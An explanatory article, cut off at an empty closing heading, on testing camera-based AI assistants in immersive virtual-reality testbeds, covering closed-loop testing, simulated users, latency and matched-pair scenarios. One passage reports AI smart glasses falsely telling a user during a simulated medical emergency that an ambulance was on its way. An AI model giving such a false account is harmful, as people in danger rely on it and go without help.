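# Testing AI assistants in immersive virtual reality before field use: method, findings and limits

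## What an immersive testbed is and what it tests

An immersive testbed is a virtual environment, seen through a headset, in which a person interacts with an AI assistant under conditions the tester controls. An "AI assistant" here is a system that senses a person's surroundings and advises, warns or acts while the person does something. It may be part of smart glasses, a car, a clinic or a guide robot, but the definition excludes chatbots that only read text. Developers and researchers use these testbeds to stage situations that are rare, costly or dangerous in ordinary life and record where the assistant goes wrong before anyone relies on it.

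In an invented example, a cook wears smart glasses whose assistant follows the cooking through a camera. The assistant has an emergency mode, in which it treats the situation as dangerous and warns the cook, gives directions or calls for help. The cook lays a steak in a very hot pan, and the pan smokes. The smoke could mean a good sear or oil that is about to catch fire, and the assistant has very little video to tell which.

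The assistant can fail in several ways. Misread intent means acting on a goal the user does not have, such as assuming that the cook wants the meat done gently and telling her to turn down the heat. Missing context means lacking or ignoring a fact about the situation that would have changed the right response. For example, the assistant may recognise the sear but overlook the tea towel lying against the burner. An emergency misfire is an emergency mode that starts without an emergency, fails to start in one, or gives wrong directions. Calling the fire brigade over a steak is a misfire, and so is telling the cook to throw water on burning fat. One event can belong under several headings, since the needless call may well have begun with a misread intent.

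Testers need a written statement of what the assistant should do before they can call anything a failure. They therefore work from a scenario, which is a scripted situation with a starting state, a user goal, planned events and a stated correct behaviour for the assistant. A failure case is a recorded situation in which the assistant did not behave as specified in the scenario.

### Why recordings and field trials miss these failures

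A simple way to test the kitchen assistant is to play it a video of somebody cooking and compare its remarks with reference answers. This shows whether it can recognise smoke, but not how its advice affects the cook, who does the same thing in the video whatever the assistant says. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with simulated cooks who respond. In a closed-loop test like this, the assistant's response changes what the user does next, so the test can show whether a cook told to "take the pan off the heat" grabs a scorching handle.

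Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, compared results from recorded routines with results from interactive simulation. They tested two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which learn a household's routines so that a robot can put objects where the resident will want them. Against recorded routines, the methods reached F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the robot does something wrong or misses a chance to help.) The scores dropped to 0.216 and 0.002 in simulated homes, where a language model played the resident and could accept the robot's placement, undo it, or move the object somewhere better. In the worst case, with STREAK, the robot created a net of about 1.6 extra actions for every action the resident would have performed alone.

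Patel and Chernova give two reasons for the gap. A wrong action leaves the home in a state that the training records never contained, where the robot makes more mistakes. Successful help also changes what the person does, because someone freed from one task turns to another. The measured drop mostly reflects the wrong actions, since the simulated residents kept nearly the same goals throughout. The size of the drop also depends heavily on how the resident is simulated. STREAK scored 0.296 instead of 0.002 with a simpler scripted resident, who works around the robot without responding to it. Both methods still lost more than half their score with either resident.

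Driving research has the same problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that a car that cuts in sharply can look safe in a replay because the other vehicle keeps to its recorded path, whereas in a reactive simulation that vehicle may brake or swerve and cause a collision. The study also cites a finding by the self-driving company Waymo that replay error tracks closed-loop failures within a single family of models, though not across families. So recordings may still be a fair way to compare successive versions of one assistant. They also reduce noise, which is why *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) had raters judge smart-glasses assistants from recorded sessions. In live sessions, it argues, differences in hardware and network connection would be mixed up with the quality of the AI. Using recordings is reasonable for judging which assistant understood the request,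 but much less so for judging what the wearer does with the answer.

Field trials have real users who react, but rare events can take a long time to appear. If an event occurs once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 uses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, and they cannot speed this up by causing dangerous events such as fires in people's kitchens. Often the public finds the problem instead. In September 2022 Apple released a crash-detection feature that calls the emergency services when a device registers what looks like a car crash. Between 18 September and 9 October, one emergency centre in Warren County, Ohio, received 12 calls from the iPhones of people riding a roller coaster, according to the University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022), a news item relaying a local station's report. Skiers and snowmobilers also set off the feature, and Apple later updated the software,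 according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. Testing in virtual reality would not necessarily have caught the problem, because somebody would have had to think of roller coasters, and a headset does not shake a phone the way a ride does.

In a case from November 2026, one pair of AI smart glasses falsely claimed that an ambulance was on its way during a medical emergency, *Don't buy AI smart glasses, warns Dutch privacy watchdog* (Barlow, 2026) reports. The emergency was simulated as part of the Dutch data protection authority's examination of six pairs on sale in the Netherlands, according to News Made Clear's *Dutch privacy watchdog advises against buying AI camera glasses after tests* (2026). The simulation exposed the fault without a real casualty, and the manufacturer could have run the same test before the glasses went on sale.

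### Who is real: the user, the assistant or both

Testers can stage the smoking pan scenario with a human cook and the actual software, a human cook and a person posing as the software, or the actual software and a program posing as the cook. This choice determines which failures they can see.

When a person in a headset uses a working assistant, researchers can test together what the model perceives, how its message reaches the person, and how the person interprets it. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), 21 participants looked through productivity apps in virtual reality, once with static descriptions only, once with a chat assistant and once with an avatar assistant. They could ask the language model behind both assistants whatever they liked. The main advantage of this setup is that participants ask questions nobody could script in advance. But it is slow (these sessions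 took about an hour each), and no two runs are the same.

Some of these studies are partly staged. In *Sensible Agent* (2025), ten people wore a headset and tried an assistant that offers help unasked, in 360-degree videos of places such as a restaurant and a bus, and in physically staged scenes that included a kitchen. They reported lower mental demand than with an assistant that waits for voice questions, 21 against 65 out of 100. A language model chose what to offer, but the experimenter triggered it after the participant tapped the headset to signal readiness, and the researchers entered by hand such facts as whether the user was in a hurry or knew the place. The study therefore could not test whether the assistant would speak up at the right moment or notice the hurry for itself, which are the abilities that matter most for emergency misfires and missing context.

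In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays all or part of the assistant. In the virtual kitchen, this wizard can see the towel, knows the recipe and can give the right warning at the right time. The session therefore tests how people respond to good advice, but not whether any software would produce it. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a study outside virtual reality in which fourteen people explored a data dashboard while a researcher watched their screens and sent messages posing as an AI. Its stated purpose was to learn what people expect of such help, not to judge whether the interventions were appropriate.

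According to *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026), the wizard originally stood in for the hardest parts of an unfinished system. Developers then replaced the wizard with code one part at a time, checking after each replacement that the whole system worked no worse than before. The paper criticizes research on human-robot interaction for largely abandoning this process and leaving the wizard in place. The original method is more useful for testing assistants because it provides a human benchmark that the software has to match.

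Testers can also keep the working assistant and replace the person with a simulated user, a program (now usually a language model) that plays the person being assisted. Nobody wears the headset, so this is not strictly an immersive testbed, though the virtual world can be the same. *Ludi 0.1* (2026) describes such a setup for a home robot, with a scripted user, generated homes that researchers can reproduce exactly, and the same tool interface and system prompt as on the physical machine. Testers can repeat the smoking-pan scene as often as they like and change one detail each time. The simulated user is the weak point. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) reports that simulated people responded to an assistant's unprompted approaches more often than real participants did, so a tester who trusted them would underestimate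 how often a cook ignores the assistant.

Using these arrangements together helps to locate a fault. A failure in the kitchen may come from the model, the interface, or how the cook and the assistant interact.

| Where the fault lies | In the invented kitchen | A way to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The assistant takes searing smoke for a fire | Run the scene with a simulated user and compare the assistant's output with the true state of the pan |
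| Interface | The warning is correct, but the extractor fan drowns it out | Have a wizard send the correct warning through the same speaker |
| Human-assistant pair | The cook hears a correct warning and ignores it, because earlier ones were false | Put a person and the working assistant through a whole session |

In a wizard test, a late warning may be the fault of the wizard rather than the speaker, because wizards respond at human speed and make mistakes. Faults of the pair are the easiest to overlook, since each half can pass its own test. Repairing the model can even make them worse. If a developer makes the assistant more sensitive so that it misses fewer fires, it will probably raise more false alarms, and the cook will learn to ignore it sooner.

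### From virtual incidents to virtual co-workers

An early testbed for AI tools, described in *A Virtual Environment with Multi-Robot Navigation, Analytics, and Decision Support* (Smyth, Fennell and colleagues, 2018), used a game engine to model a train carrying radioactive material in a rural setting. It had no headset and no test users. Simulated drones divided up the scene and photographed it, and an image model picked out the relevant objects. A probabilistic program estimated whether the threat was chemical, biological or radiological, and a search tool ranked the operating procedures that might apply. The method still rests on the paper's reasoning that such incidents are rare, dangerous and not part of anyone's routine work, so the tools have to be developed and evaluated in simulation. A companion paper, *A Virtual Testbed for Critical Incident Investigation* (Smyth, Abinesh and colleagues,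 2018), adds that training and fielding such systems outside a simulation is expensive and sometimes impossible.

Both papers are demonstrations and give no accuracy figures. The image model had also trained on pictures from the same virtual scene, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work on a real railway line. This concern is known as the reality gap, the difference between what a system senses and does in simulation and in the real world. The team prepared for the move outdoors by using a communications protocol that real drones, cameras and sensors also support.

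In *eXtended Artificial Intelligence*, Wienrich and Latoschik (2021) of the University of Würzburg proposed extended reality (XR, the umbrella term for virtual, augmented and mixed reality) as a testbed for human-AI interaction, including how people react to AI. Their argument draws on social psychology, where researchers studying how people react to a partner have to hold the partner's behaviour constant or vary it systematically. This is hard with human partners and much easier with virtual ones. It is also hard with robots and other embodied AI systems, and building every variant would be expensive. In XR a researcher can change a robot's voice, body or workplace in software, and can let people misuse it without anyone coming to harm.

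Two experiments illustrate the proposal. In one, 35 students sorted packages in a virtual factory alongside a robot. The robot handed over packages of the right colour, and the student threw each into one of two shafts according to its letter. Every student worked with both a silent robot and one that made small talk ("What is your favorite movie?"), in balanced order. A hidden person supplied the talking robot's replies. On five-point scales, the students rated the talking robot as more human-like (2.35 against 1.46) and eerier (2.78 against 2.03). They also reported more mental demand when working with it (23 against 15 out of 100). Women, but not men, rated the talking robot more positively than the silent one. The abstract presents this difference as a main finding, although the analysis was exploratory and 24 of the 35 students were women.

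In the other experiment, 30 students took a quiz of 40 hard questions in virtual reality. They had ten seconds to pick one of four answers, then heard a recommendation from a floating sphere and could change their answer. The recommendations were scripted to be always right for some students and right 75 per cent of the time for others. Each student met both a plain white sphere and a metallic patterned one. Students gave higher ratings for competence and trust when the recommendations were always right, whichever surface the sphere had, while the plain sphere seemed friendlier. The paper contradicts itself about which surface seemed less risky, giving the patterned sphere in the results and the plain one in the closing summary. The abstract also claims an "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit a simple system with more intelligence than it has. That is hard to reconcile with competence ratings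 that followed the accuracy of the answers.

These results are weak, and Wienrich and Latoschik offer them as illustrations. They label differences as significant "by trend" up to p = 0.2, a threshold that one comparison in five would pass by chance alone. Neither experiment contained a working AI, so neither could have produced a misread intent or an error caused by the software itself. The reported outcomes are all ratings and do not include how often students followed the sphere into a wrong answer, which the quiz was well suited to record.

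The paper identifies the assumption behind every headset study, that people behave in the study as they would in the setting it stands for. It credits XR with high ecological validity, the degree to which the two behaviours match. Ecological validity differs from presence, the user's sense of being in the virtual place. A cook may feel entirely present in a virtual kitchen and still ignore an alarm she would obey at home, because she knows that nothing can burn. Wienrich and Latoschik base their confidence largely on earlier research into how people treat virtual humans, and they concede that they cannot be sure XR results predict how people will behave with real AI systems. They write that researchers would have to compare the same interactions in XR and in real settings to find out.

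## Building the simulated world and connecting the assistant

A tester has to present the same simulated world to both the user and the assistant. For example, a cook wearing the headset sees and hears a kitchen. The assistant should receive only what the camera, microphone and motion sensor on her glasses would pick up in a real kitchen, and its answer should reach her only when and how the glasses could deliver it. If the testbed gives the assistant more than the glasses could, the test will miss failures that would occur in the field.

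### The path from the pan to the assistant and back

*Pro²Assist* (2026) describes how data moves through an assistant that runs on real hardware and guides people through long tasks step by step. An app on a pair of smart glasses collects images, movement data and sound and sends them over WiFi to a server. The server runs the models, and the glasses display the reply. A testbed has to imitate each of these links and also simulate the wearer's surroundings.

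That world starts as a world state, the simulator's record of where each object is and what condition it is in. Zheng and colleagues store it as a scene graph, which lists objects with their attributes (a dishwasher is open or closed) and the relations between them (the plates are inside the dishwasher). In the invented kitchen, the graph would record how hot the oil is, the smoke above the pan and the tea towel lying against the burner.

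From this state, the engine draws an image for each of the cook's eyes and places sounds around her. It also has to draw a separate view for the assistant, from the camera's position on the glasses and with that camera's field of view, resolution and frame rate. If the tester copies the headset view instead, the assistant may receive an image of a towel that the real camera would have cut off, and the test would then miss a failure caused by missing context.

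The assistant's model then processes the pictures and either produces a message or stays silent. The testbed plays or displays the message, the cook acts, the engine works out the new state, and the loop starts again. Zheng and colleagues write the loop as three functions, which in words are:

- new state = T(old state, user's action)
- picture = R(new state)
- message = A(pictures so far, conversation so far)

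T stands for the rules of the simulated world, R for the renderer and A for the assistant. The assistant's message does not appear in the first line because it changes the world only through what the user does next.

To replay a failure, the tester needs a record from every step, with all the times taken from one clock.

| Step | What to log | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|---|
| World state | Position and condition of every object, random seed, software version | The pan has to smoke at the same moment again |
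| Rendering for the person | Head position, frame rate, volume of each sound | To tell whether the cook could see or hear the warning |
| Sensor stream | The exact images, audio and readings the assistant received | A new rendering may differ from the one that caused the error |
| Inference | Model version, instructions, settings, full output, start and finish times | The same model may answer differently next time |
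| Delivery | When the message started and ended, and where it appeared | A late warning can look like an ignored one |
| User's action | Movements of head and hands, speech, button presses | To tell whether she acted before or after the warning |
| New state | What changed and which action changed it | To connect the advice with the outcome |

*VES* (Real and Araujo, 2021), a platform for developing navigation aids for blind people, keeps part of such a record. It stores the position and orientation of each tracked body part every 20 milliseconds, and separately stores the points where the simulated sensors met an object. Language models make replay harder. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, uses a seed to fix every random element of a run except the language models' output. The tester therefore has to save the assistant's actual words. The tester can then play them back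 to see what happened to this cook, and run the model many times on the stored images to see whether the failure recurs.

### Pictures or perfect labels

Giving the assistant the simulator's own correct labels for everything in the room is easier than making it recognise objects in pictures. But an assistant told "steak searing, no flame" cannot mistake the sear for a fire, so the test cannot reveal errors of perception. Labels also weaken the test of whether the assistant misses context, because a complete list always includes the towel. The test can still show whether the assistant ignores the towel, but not whether it would have noticed it in a picture.

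*Demonstrating HumanTHOR* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) puts a person and a robot in the same simulated home. The person wears a headset and has to find an object and move it to a given place, such as putting a remote control on a bed. The robot searches separately and, when it finds the object, can send a picture with a short text. The person accepts or declines with a button, and accepting brings up a map. The simulator can supply the robot with colour images and depth readings, but neither of the two robots in the user study had to recognise objects from them. One explored by a fixed rule and received correct detections of objects within 1.5 metres, while the other had the position of every object from the start.

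Eighteen people took part, six in each condition, with 90 seconds per task. They succeeded in 63.8 per cent of tasks alone, 72.9 per cent with the exploring robot and 91.4 per cent with the fully informed one. The difference shows how much good information helps, but not how users fare when the robot misidentifies an object, such as mistaking a stapler for the remote control. Outside the user study, Wang and colleagues also tried a model that navigates from camera images. It found an apple in simple cases and failed in others. Participants could tell the experimenter when they had pressed the wrong button, which would not have been clear from a log of button presses alone.

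An earlier design let developers choose what input their assistant received. In *Augmented reality powers a cognitive assistant for the blind*, Liu, Stiles and Meister (2018) published a virtual living room to which anyone could connect a visual aid for blind people. The user wears a wireless headset and walks around a real area of 4 by 4 metres. The software computes the view from the user's position, and the aid can use this view in real time. Other laboratories can run the same virtual room without furnishing a physical copy.

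Four blindfolded sighted people tried two aids there. CARA, the team's own system, plays each object's name from the object's location, while an older system called The vOICe turns the image into sound. With CARA, people reached a randomly placed chair in about 10 seconds on average. With The vOICe, most wandered about and sometimes bumped into it by accident. The comparison was uneven because CARA read out name tags already attached to the 16 objects in the room, while The vOICe had only the image. Liu and colleagues focused on the interface because they expected computer vision to solve recognition soon. They also point out that The vOICe takes long training, and their participants had practised for about ten minutes. The result is good evidence that people can follow spoken names when the names are correct.

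*VirtualEnv* (Swain, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers both kinds of input on a newer platform, built on the game engine Unreal Engine 5. It has more than 20,000 objects, and AI agents can use a scene graph, colour images, depth, and a version of the image that marks which object each pixel belongs to. The agents do household tasks alone or in teams, with no person in a headset. Of their failures, 18.5 per cent came from pursuing an object that did not exist, 15.2 per cent from wrong assumptions about an object's state, and 9.8 per cent from confusing similar-looking objects. Because the agents received the graph and visual input together, these shares do not cleanly separate errors of perception from errors of planning.

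Running each scenario twice, once with correct labels and once with pictures, would help identify the cause of an error. If the kitchen assistant calls the fire brigade needlessly even with correct labels, its judgement is at fault. If it does so only with pictures, its perception is probably at fault, although a rendered flame may be easier or harder to recognise than a filmed one.

The labels can also be wrong. VirtualEnv lets a language model edit a scene on request, for example to put a key inside a box, and then compares the scene graph with the rendered view to catch mismatches. Without this check, a tester might blame the assistant for overlooking a towel that was in the graph but missing from the rendered view.

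### How late the answer arrives

A simulator can stop and wait for the assistant to finish, but hot oil cannot. To account for this, Zheng and colleagues divide simulated time into ticks and convert the assistant's measured response time into a delay:

d = ceil(latency / tick length)

"Ceil" means rounding up to the next whole number. In their household simulator, the user moves one metre per tick. They assume that walking a metre takes 1.2 seconds, so each tick lasts 1.2 seconds. A response that takes 5 seconds arrives 5 ticks late, because 5 / 1.2 is about 4.2, which rounds up to 5. The user carries on in the meantime. In the invented kitchen, the assistant would be responding to a picture of a smoking pan, but the pan might already be in the sink by the time the cook heard the answer.

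Rounding up makes the assistant look slower than it is. A 5-second delay becomes five ticks, which last 6 seconds, and a reply that takes a tenth of a second still counts as a full tick. This hardly matters when someone is crossing a room, but it does when they are reaching for a hot handle. Voice tests use much shorter ticks. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), which tests voice assistants with a simulated caller, exchanges audio in ticks of, for example, 200 milliseconds, so a 5-second delay is exactly 25 ticks. Both sides can speak during the same tick, so they can interrupt each other. The simulated clock stops while a language model composes the caller's next words and a speech program voices them, which is fair because a real caller would not need that computing time. Stopping the clock for the assistant would hide a delay that real users would experience.

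Zheng and colleagues ran their tests both with measured delays and with the same two-tick delay for every assistant in the cooking and household scenes. A fixed delay is better for comparing how well models understand a scene. A measured delay is closer to what a wearer would experience, but it also depends on the server and connection used. Measured delays lowered the success of all the leading models they tried.

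People in a headset can't be paused while the assistant prepares a reply, so they experience any delay. In *Wait for It* (2026), participants chatted in a virtual café with a character called Alex. One program turned their speech into text, a language model wrote the reply, and another program spoke it. The whole process took about 2 seconds on average. Testers can add delay to this set-up to see the effect of a worse connection, but they cannot test an assistant that answers faster than the equipment allows.

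Real and Araujo built deliberate delay into their platform. Each device holds its own copy of the virtual scene and queues incoming updates to it. About every 20 milliseconds, the device applies all, some or none of the queued updates, following a fixed or random rule. It can also discard updates to imitate lost data. In a trial with a random rule, the average delay rose from 17 milliseconds to 32 with one setting and 60 with another, and the longest delay rose from 142 milliseconds to 220 and 330. The platform can delay sound and vibration by different amounts, so a developer could test what happens when a guide's two signals don't match. The trial measured only the delays, not how they affected anyone walking.

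Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation and Training Platform for Remote-Sighted Assistance*, studied a much longer delay. In their system, a sighted person watches video from a blind person's camera and steers them with vibrations. The simulator adds a delay of 1.5 seconds: 0.9 for the video and 0.6 for the walker's reaction. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the walker is 1.5 metres ahead of where the guide sees them. The simulated walker also makes turning errors based on measurements from five blindfolded people, who tended to turn further than instructed. Guides who had trained in the simulator then led a blindfolded person along a real 15-metre course. They took 32 per cent less time than untrained guides, and the walker touched obstacles or boundaries 58 per cent less often. Only 12 people acted as guides, but the result suggests that a fairly crude model of delay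 and human error can prepare someone to guide a real person, and the same model could be used to test an AI guide.

### Modelled rooms, scanned rooms and video

Most testbeds use modelled rooms, because a tester can move, open or set fire to anything in them. Wang and colleagues generated 1,583 tasks of fetching and placing objects from 10 scenes by rearranging the objects according to where people would expect to find them. This variety can reveal an assistant that copes with one kitchen layout but not another. However, a modelled room contains only what somebody thought to put in it, so a test can't show whether an assistant would overlook something the modeller left out, such as a tea towel. In a survey by Swain and colleagues, 31 people rated VirtualEnv the most realistic-looking of five platforms, at 4.46 out of 5, but a kitchen with realistic graphics can still be unnaturally tidy.

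Scanning a real place gives the tester accurate distances and sight lines. Bilau, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Reality-to-VR Pipeline for Ecologically Valid Aging-in-Place Research*, laser-scanned a kitchen in a research house at Georgia Tech. They aligned two scans with an average error of 1.2 millimetres, then traced the room by hand in simple shapes, because the raw scan was too heavy for the game engine and did not mark doors and walls as separate objects. The glass microwave door and the steel fridge scattered the laser, and removing the resulting false points took about 30 per cent of the processing time. A scan is also static, so developers have to separate every drawer that should open and make it movable.

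The finished kitchen ran at 90 frames per second, which helps to prevent nausea. The team could also swap its closed cupboards for open shelves. Seventeen older adults fetched objects in both versions and reported a lower workload with the open shelves (6.61 against 8.32). Their sickness scores did not rise significantly, though a study this small could easily miss a modest rise. The study involved no AI assistant and did not compare behaviour in the virtual and real kitchens. In a test of smart glasses, such a scan could show that a cupboard door blocks the camera's view of the burner, but it would still lack any clutter that the team did not trace.

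*Sensible Agent* used 360-degree video, which captures real clutter and lighting without anyone having to model them. In a kitchen scene, the wearer can turn her head but cannot lean to see behind a pan or take it off the heat. Testers can use video to find out whether an assistant misreads a scene or speaks at an awkward moment, but not what happens when the wearer follows its advice, because a recording cannot respond to her actions.

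### Imitating smart glasses inside a headset

Augmented-reality glasses show text or graphics over the real world. A virtual-reality headset covers the eyes, so the testbed has to draw both the surroundings, such as a kitchen, and the text or graphics over them. *Simulating Wearable Urban Augmented Reality Experiences in VR* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that did this. In one, 18 people found their way through a virtual city using a map displayed by simulated glasses. In the other, 24 people used the simulated glasses to ask self-driving cars to let them cross a road.

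The method exposed problems of attention and safety well. Some participants complained that a map in front of them hid the street. Ten of the 24 pedestrians did not notice a green overlay on the cars that meant it was safe to cross, and one took it for "just a green car". Some of this confusion may come from the simulation, since the car and the overlay are both computer graphics in a headset. Two participants could not tell whether a text message belonged to the glasses or to the test software. Tran and colleagues therefore used glowing, translucent colours and left a small gap between the overlay and the car, much as real glasses often place graphics slightly off target. They advise against using the method to judge colour, transparency or legibility, which depend on the headset's screen.

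Ram, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SimulataR*, measured how closely an imitation can match real augmented-reality glasses. They laid designs over first-person video on a desktop monitor, darkened the video to match the tint of the lenses, and adjusted the designs for the surrounding light. Twelve experienced users judged the same designs on the monitor and on two real models of glasses. The match was good indoors and in dim light. For the Nreal Light, people sitting in a dimly lit room rated the similarity at 6.17 out of 7. For the other model, the HoloLens 2, the rating fell to 2.58 when people walked outdoors in bright light, where the imitation made the graphics look clearer than they really were. A VR test could also make text look clearer than it would in the field. A cook might easily read "turn off the gas" in a virtual kitchen but be unable to make it out in a sunlit real one.

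### Talking and moving

Typed text is the simplest way to connect a person or simulated user to the assistant, and Zheng and colleagues use it. Testing with text can show when the assistant misunderstands the intent of a clear sentence, but not when it mishears a word, when an extractor fan drowns out a warning, or how many seconds the warning takes to say aloud. Testing with speech can reveal these problems, but the tester must then work out whether the microphone, the speech recogniser or the language model caused them. Keeping both the audio and the transcript usually makes it possible to tell. *τ-Voice* also varies the accent, speaking style and background sound of its simulated callers, so that a tester can change one at a time.

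Movement involves a similar trade-off between convenience and what the test can reveal. A seated person can cross a whole virtual city with a joystick, which is enough to test whether directions send her the wrong way but not whether reading them would make her slow down or stumble. The joystick may also make her ill. In the studies by Tran and colleagues, 12 of the 18 joystick users mentioned motion sickness, mostly mild, compared with 3 of the 24 people who actually walked. The walkers also had a newer headset and spent less time in it, so the joystick may not explain the whole difference. A treadmill that works in every direction lets people walk long distances in a small room, but it is specialized equipment and its surface does not feel like a floor.

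Physical walking shows the most about how advice affects the body, but it needs space. Real and Araujo took 23 blindfolded sighted people to an outdoor field, where a phone on the head and sensors on the body tracked their movements. Sounds seemed to come from virtual surfaces up to 20 metres away, and in the first test participants also had a vibrating virtual cane that reached 1.2 metres. All 23 touched three virtual columns within five minutes. In the second test, without the cane, only 11 found their way out of a virtual room within three minutes, and those who failed tended to walk through its walls. Real and Araujo caution that success with a simulated aid does not guarantee the same performance with the actual device, and that performance with the device depends above all on how accurately the system tracks the user.

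Another limitation is that people can walk around the simulated world but cannot feel its walls. Nothing on the field stopped people who had lost their way, whereas they could have used a real wall to work out where they were. The invented kitchen has the same limitation. If the assistant guides the cook's hand through a virtual flame, she feels nothing and carries on, and researchers can tell only from the log of her hand movements that the advice would have burned her.

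## Writing scenarios that provoke failures

Testers learn more from situations that the assistant could easily mistake for something else than from scenarios with an obvious right answer. Almost any assistant will raise the alarm when flames fill the camera's view, for example. To write the harder scenarios methodically, testers can start from what the assistant is able to do.

### From a list of actions to a scenario

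The tester begins by listing every action the assistant can take. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), an environment for testing assistants on smart glasses, allows four responses at each turn: staying silent, offering help, correcting a mistake and declaring the task complete. Because silence is an option, a tester can mark it right or wrong like any other response. The invented kitchen assistant can also start its emergency mode.

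The tester then writes down how each action could harm or annoy the user. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), which discusses how smart glasses should intervene, argues for measuring missed, premature, late and unnecessary interventions separately. Each type also needs its own script, because a test for late warnings must include a moment after which the warning is useless, while a test for unnecessary warnings must include a period when nothing is wrong.

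Next, the tester looks for the cue, the fact that separates the right action from the wrong one, and writes a scenario in which this cue is ambiguous, hidden or late. For the invented kitchen, the result might look like this:

| Action | How it could go wrong | Deciding cue | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | The pan catches fire | Whether anyone is watching the pan | Hidden: the cook walks into the hall wearing the glasses, so the camera loses the pan |
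| Offer help | The cook is startled and spills hot fat | Whether she is about to move the pan | Late: she reaches for the handle just as the assistant starts to speak |
| Correct a mistake | The assistant tells her to turn down heat that she wants | How she wants the meat done | Ambiguous: she has not said, and the recipe allows both |
| Declare the task complete | She leaves a lit burner behind | Whether the burner is off | Hidden: a stockpot blocks the view of the flame |
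| Start emergency mode | The fire brigade comes out for a steak | Whether anything is burning | Ambiguous: the orange lamp in the extractor hood lights up the smoke |

The last step is to write down the correct behaviour before anyone runs the test, so that reviewers don't have to settle it afterwards. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) had trouble with this in *HIFuzz*, when they tested how a drone system handles its operators' mistakes. Four reviewers judged 29 simulated flights and at first agreed on only 17. In three flights the operator pressed the switch that stops the motors. One drone landed immediately, as it should have. Another flew back to its launch point, and the third competed with the operator for control and crashed. The flight back did no damage, but the reviewers eventually counted it as a problem because the switch was not supposed to do that.

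The statement should include limits that a tester can measure. UL 217, the American safety standard for smoke alarms, requires that an alarm 10 feet from broiling frozen hamburgers not go off until the smoke reaches a set density. ULSE, which maintains the standard, describes this test in *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217*. For spoken advice, the limit is usually a time window, and its width affects the score. Umapathi (2026), in *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026*, used an AI agent to mark the moments in videos when a wearable assistant should speak. Some marks came slightly late and fell into the next eight-second interval, so each counted as two errors, a missed intervention and a needless one. Allowing marks to be one second early or late raised the agent's score by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

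### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two scenarios that differ only in the cue that changes the correct behaviour. In both scenarios of the kitchen pair, the steak goes into the pan, the same smoke rises, and the cook turns away so that the stove leaves the camera's view. In one, she chops parsley beside the stove while the steak sears, then turns back to flip it, and the assistant should stay silent. In the other, she leaves the room to answer the telephone, and the assistant should tell her within a preset time that the pan is still on. The tester counts the pair as passed only if the assistant gets both right, so an assistant that always warns or never warns will fail.

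Research on still images shows the value of pairing dangerous scenes with similar safe ones. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested 17 models that interpret images on 100 pairs of synthetic pictures, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a class practising on a mannequin. Asked whether each scene was dangerous or safe, the models recognized 70 to 100 per cent of the emergencies but also called 31 to 96 per cent of the safe scenes dangerous. All 17 got the same seven safe scenes wrong. Choi and colleagues then told four of the models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. False alarms fell, but the models missed more emergencies, which a test containing only safe scenes would not have detected.

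Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, used 355 pairs of building-site pictures to find out why such false alarms happen. In each pair, the same worker stood close to an excavator in one picture and well away from it in the other. Of two small open models, one classed 74 per cent of the distant workers as endangered and the other classed all of them that way. Yet in most pairs both models gave the nearer worker a higher danger score, so distance affected their scores, but not enough. Zhou also made a third version of each scene with no worker, and the first model's alarm rate fell to 11 per cent. Most of its alarms therefore came from a worker and a machine simply appearing together. A third kitchen scene, with the same cook but no smoke, would similarly show whether smoke triggers the assistant's alarms.

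Making good pairs from photographs is laborious. Only 80 of Zhou's first 500 pairs passed a manual check. Most of the rest failed because the worker was too small to identify, so they would have tested the assistant's vision rather than its judgement. The labels are also somewhat disputable, since "far" meant distance within the picture and some workers stood just outside the danger zone. In a virtual kitchen, the tester can make a pair by changing one line of the script and rendering the scene again.

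An assistant may miss dangers as well as raise false alarms, so testers need to allow for both. *SafetyPairs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if pictures broke a written safety policy, and their most common error by far was to call both pictures in a pair safe.

### Testing silence

A set of scenarios that all call for help will favour an assistant that speaks at every opportunity. Umapathi's work was entered in a competition where an assistant had to decide every eight seconds whether to speak or stay silent. One early version, which had no record of its previous decisions, spoke every time. It would have scored perfectly on a test where every moment called for help. Another version never spoke at the wrong time, but it spoke at only 146 of the 1,058 moments that called for speech. The competition included moments that called for speech (54.3 per cent) and moments that called for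 silence, so neither version could do well.

The version that never stopped also suggests letting a scenario continue after the first correct warning. If the cook says "I know" and keeps searing, the assistant should not repeat the warning eight seconds later.

Makers of smoke alarms have faced the same problem for decades. A researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology says in the institute's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* that "cooking is almost a fire." People tend to disable an alarm that repeatedly goes off needlessly, and then it can't warn them of a real fire. The UL 217 standard therefore requires an alarm to sound in two tests, with flaming and smouldering foam, and to stay silent in the hamburger test.

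One scenario in which an alarm should stay silent was not enough. In *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) fried bacon, made toast and cooked several other foods in a mock kitchen beneath four new alarm models that had passed the hamburger test and six older models. As a group, the new alarms were not clearly better at staying quiet than the older ones. Mensch and colleagues still consider the hamburger test a useful baseline, because the standard now also requires alarms to be more sensitive to real fires. A tester of the kitchen assistant would need scenarios with toast, a steaming kettle and birthday candles as well as the one with the steak.

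### The NEO grid

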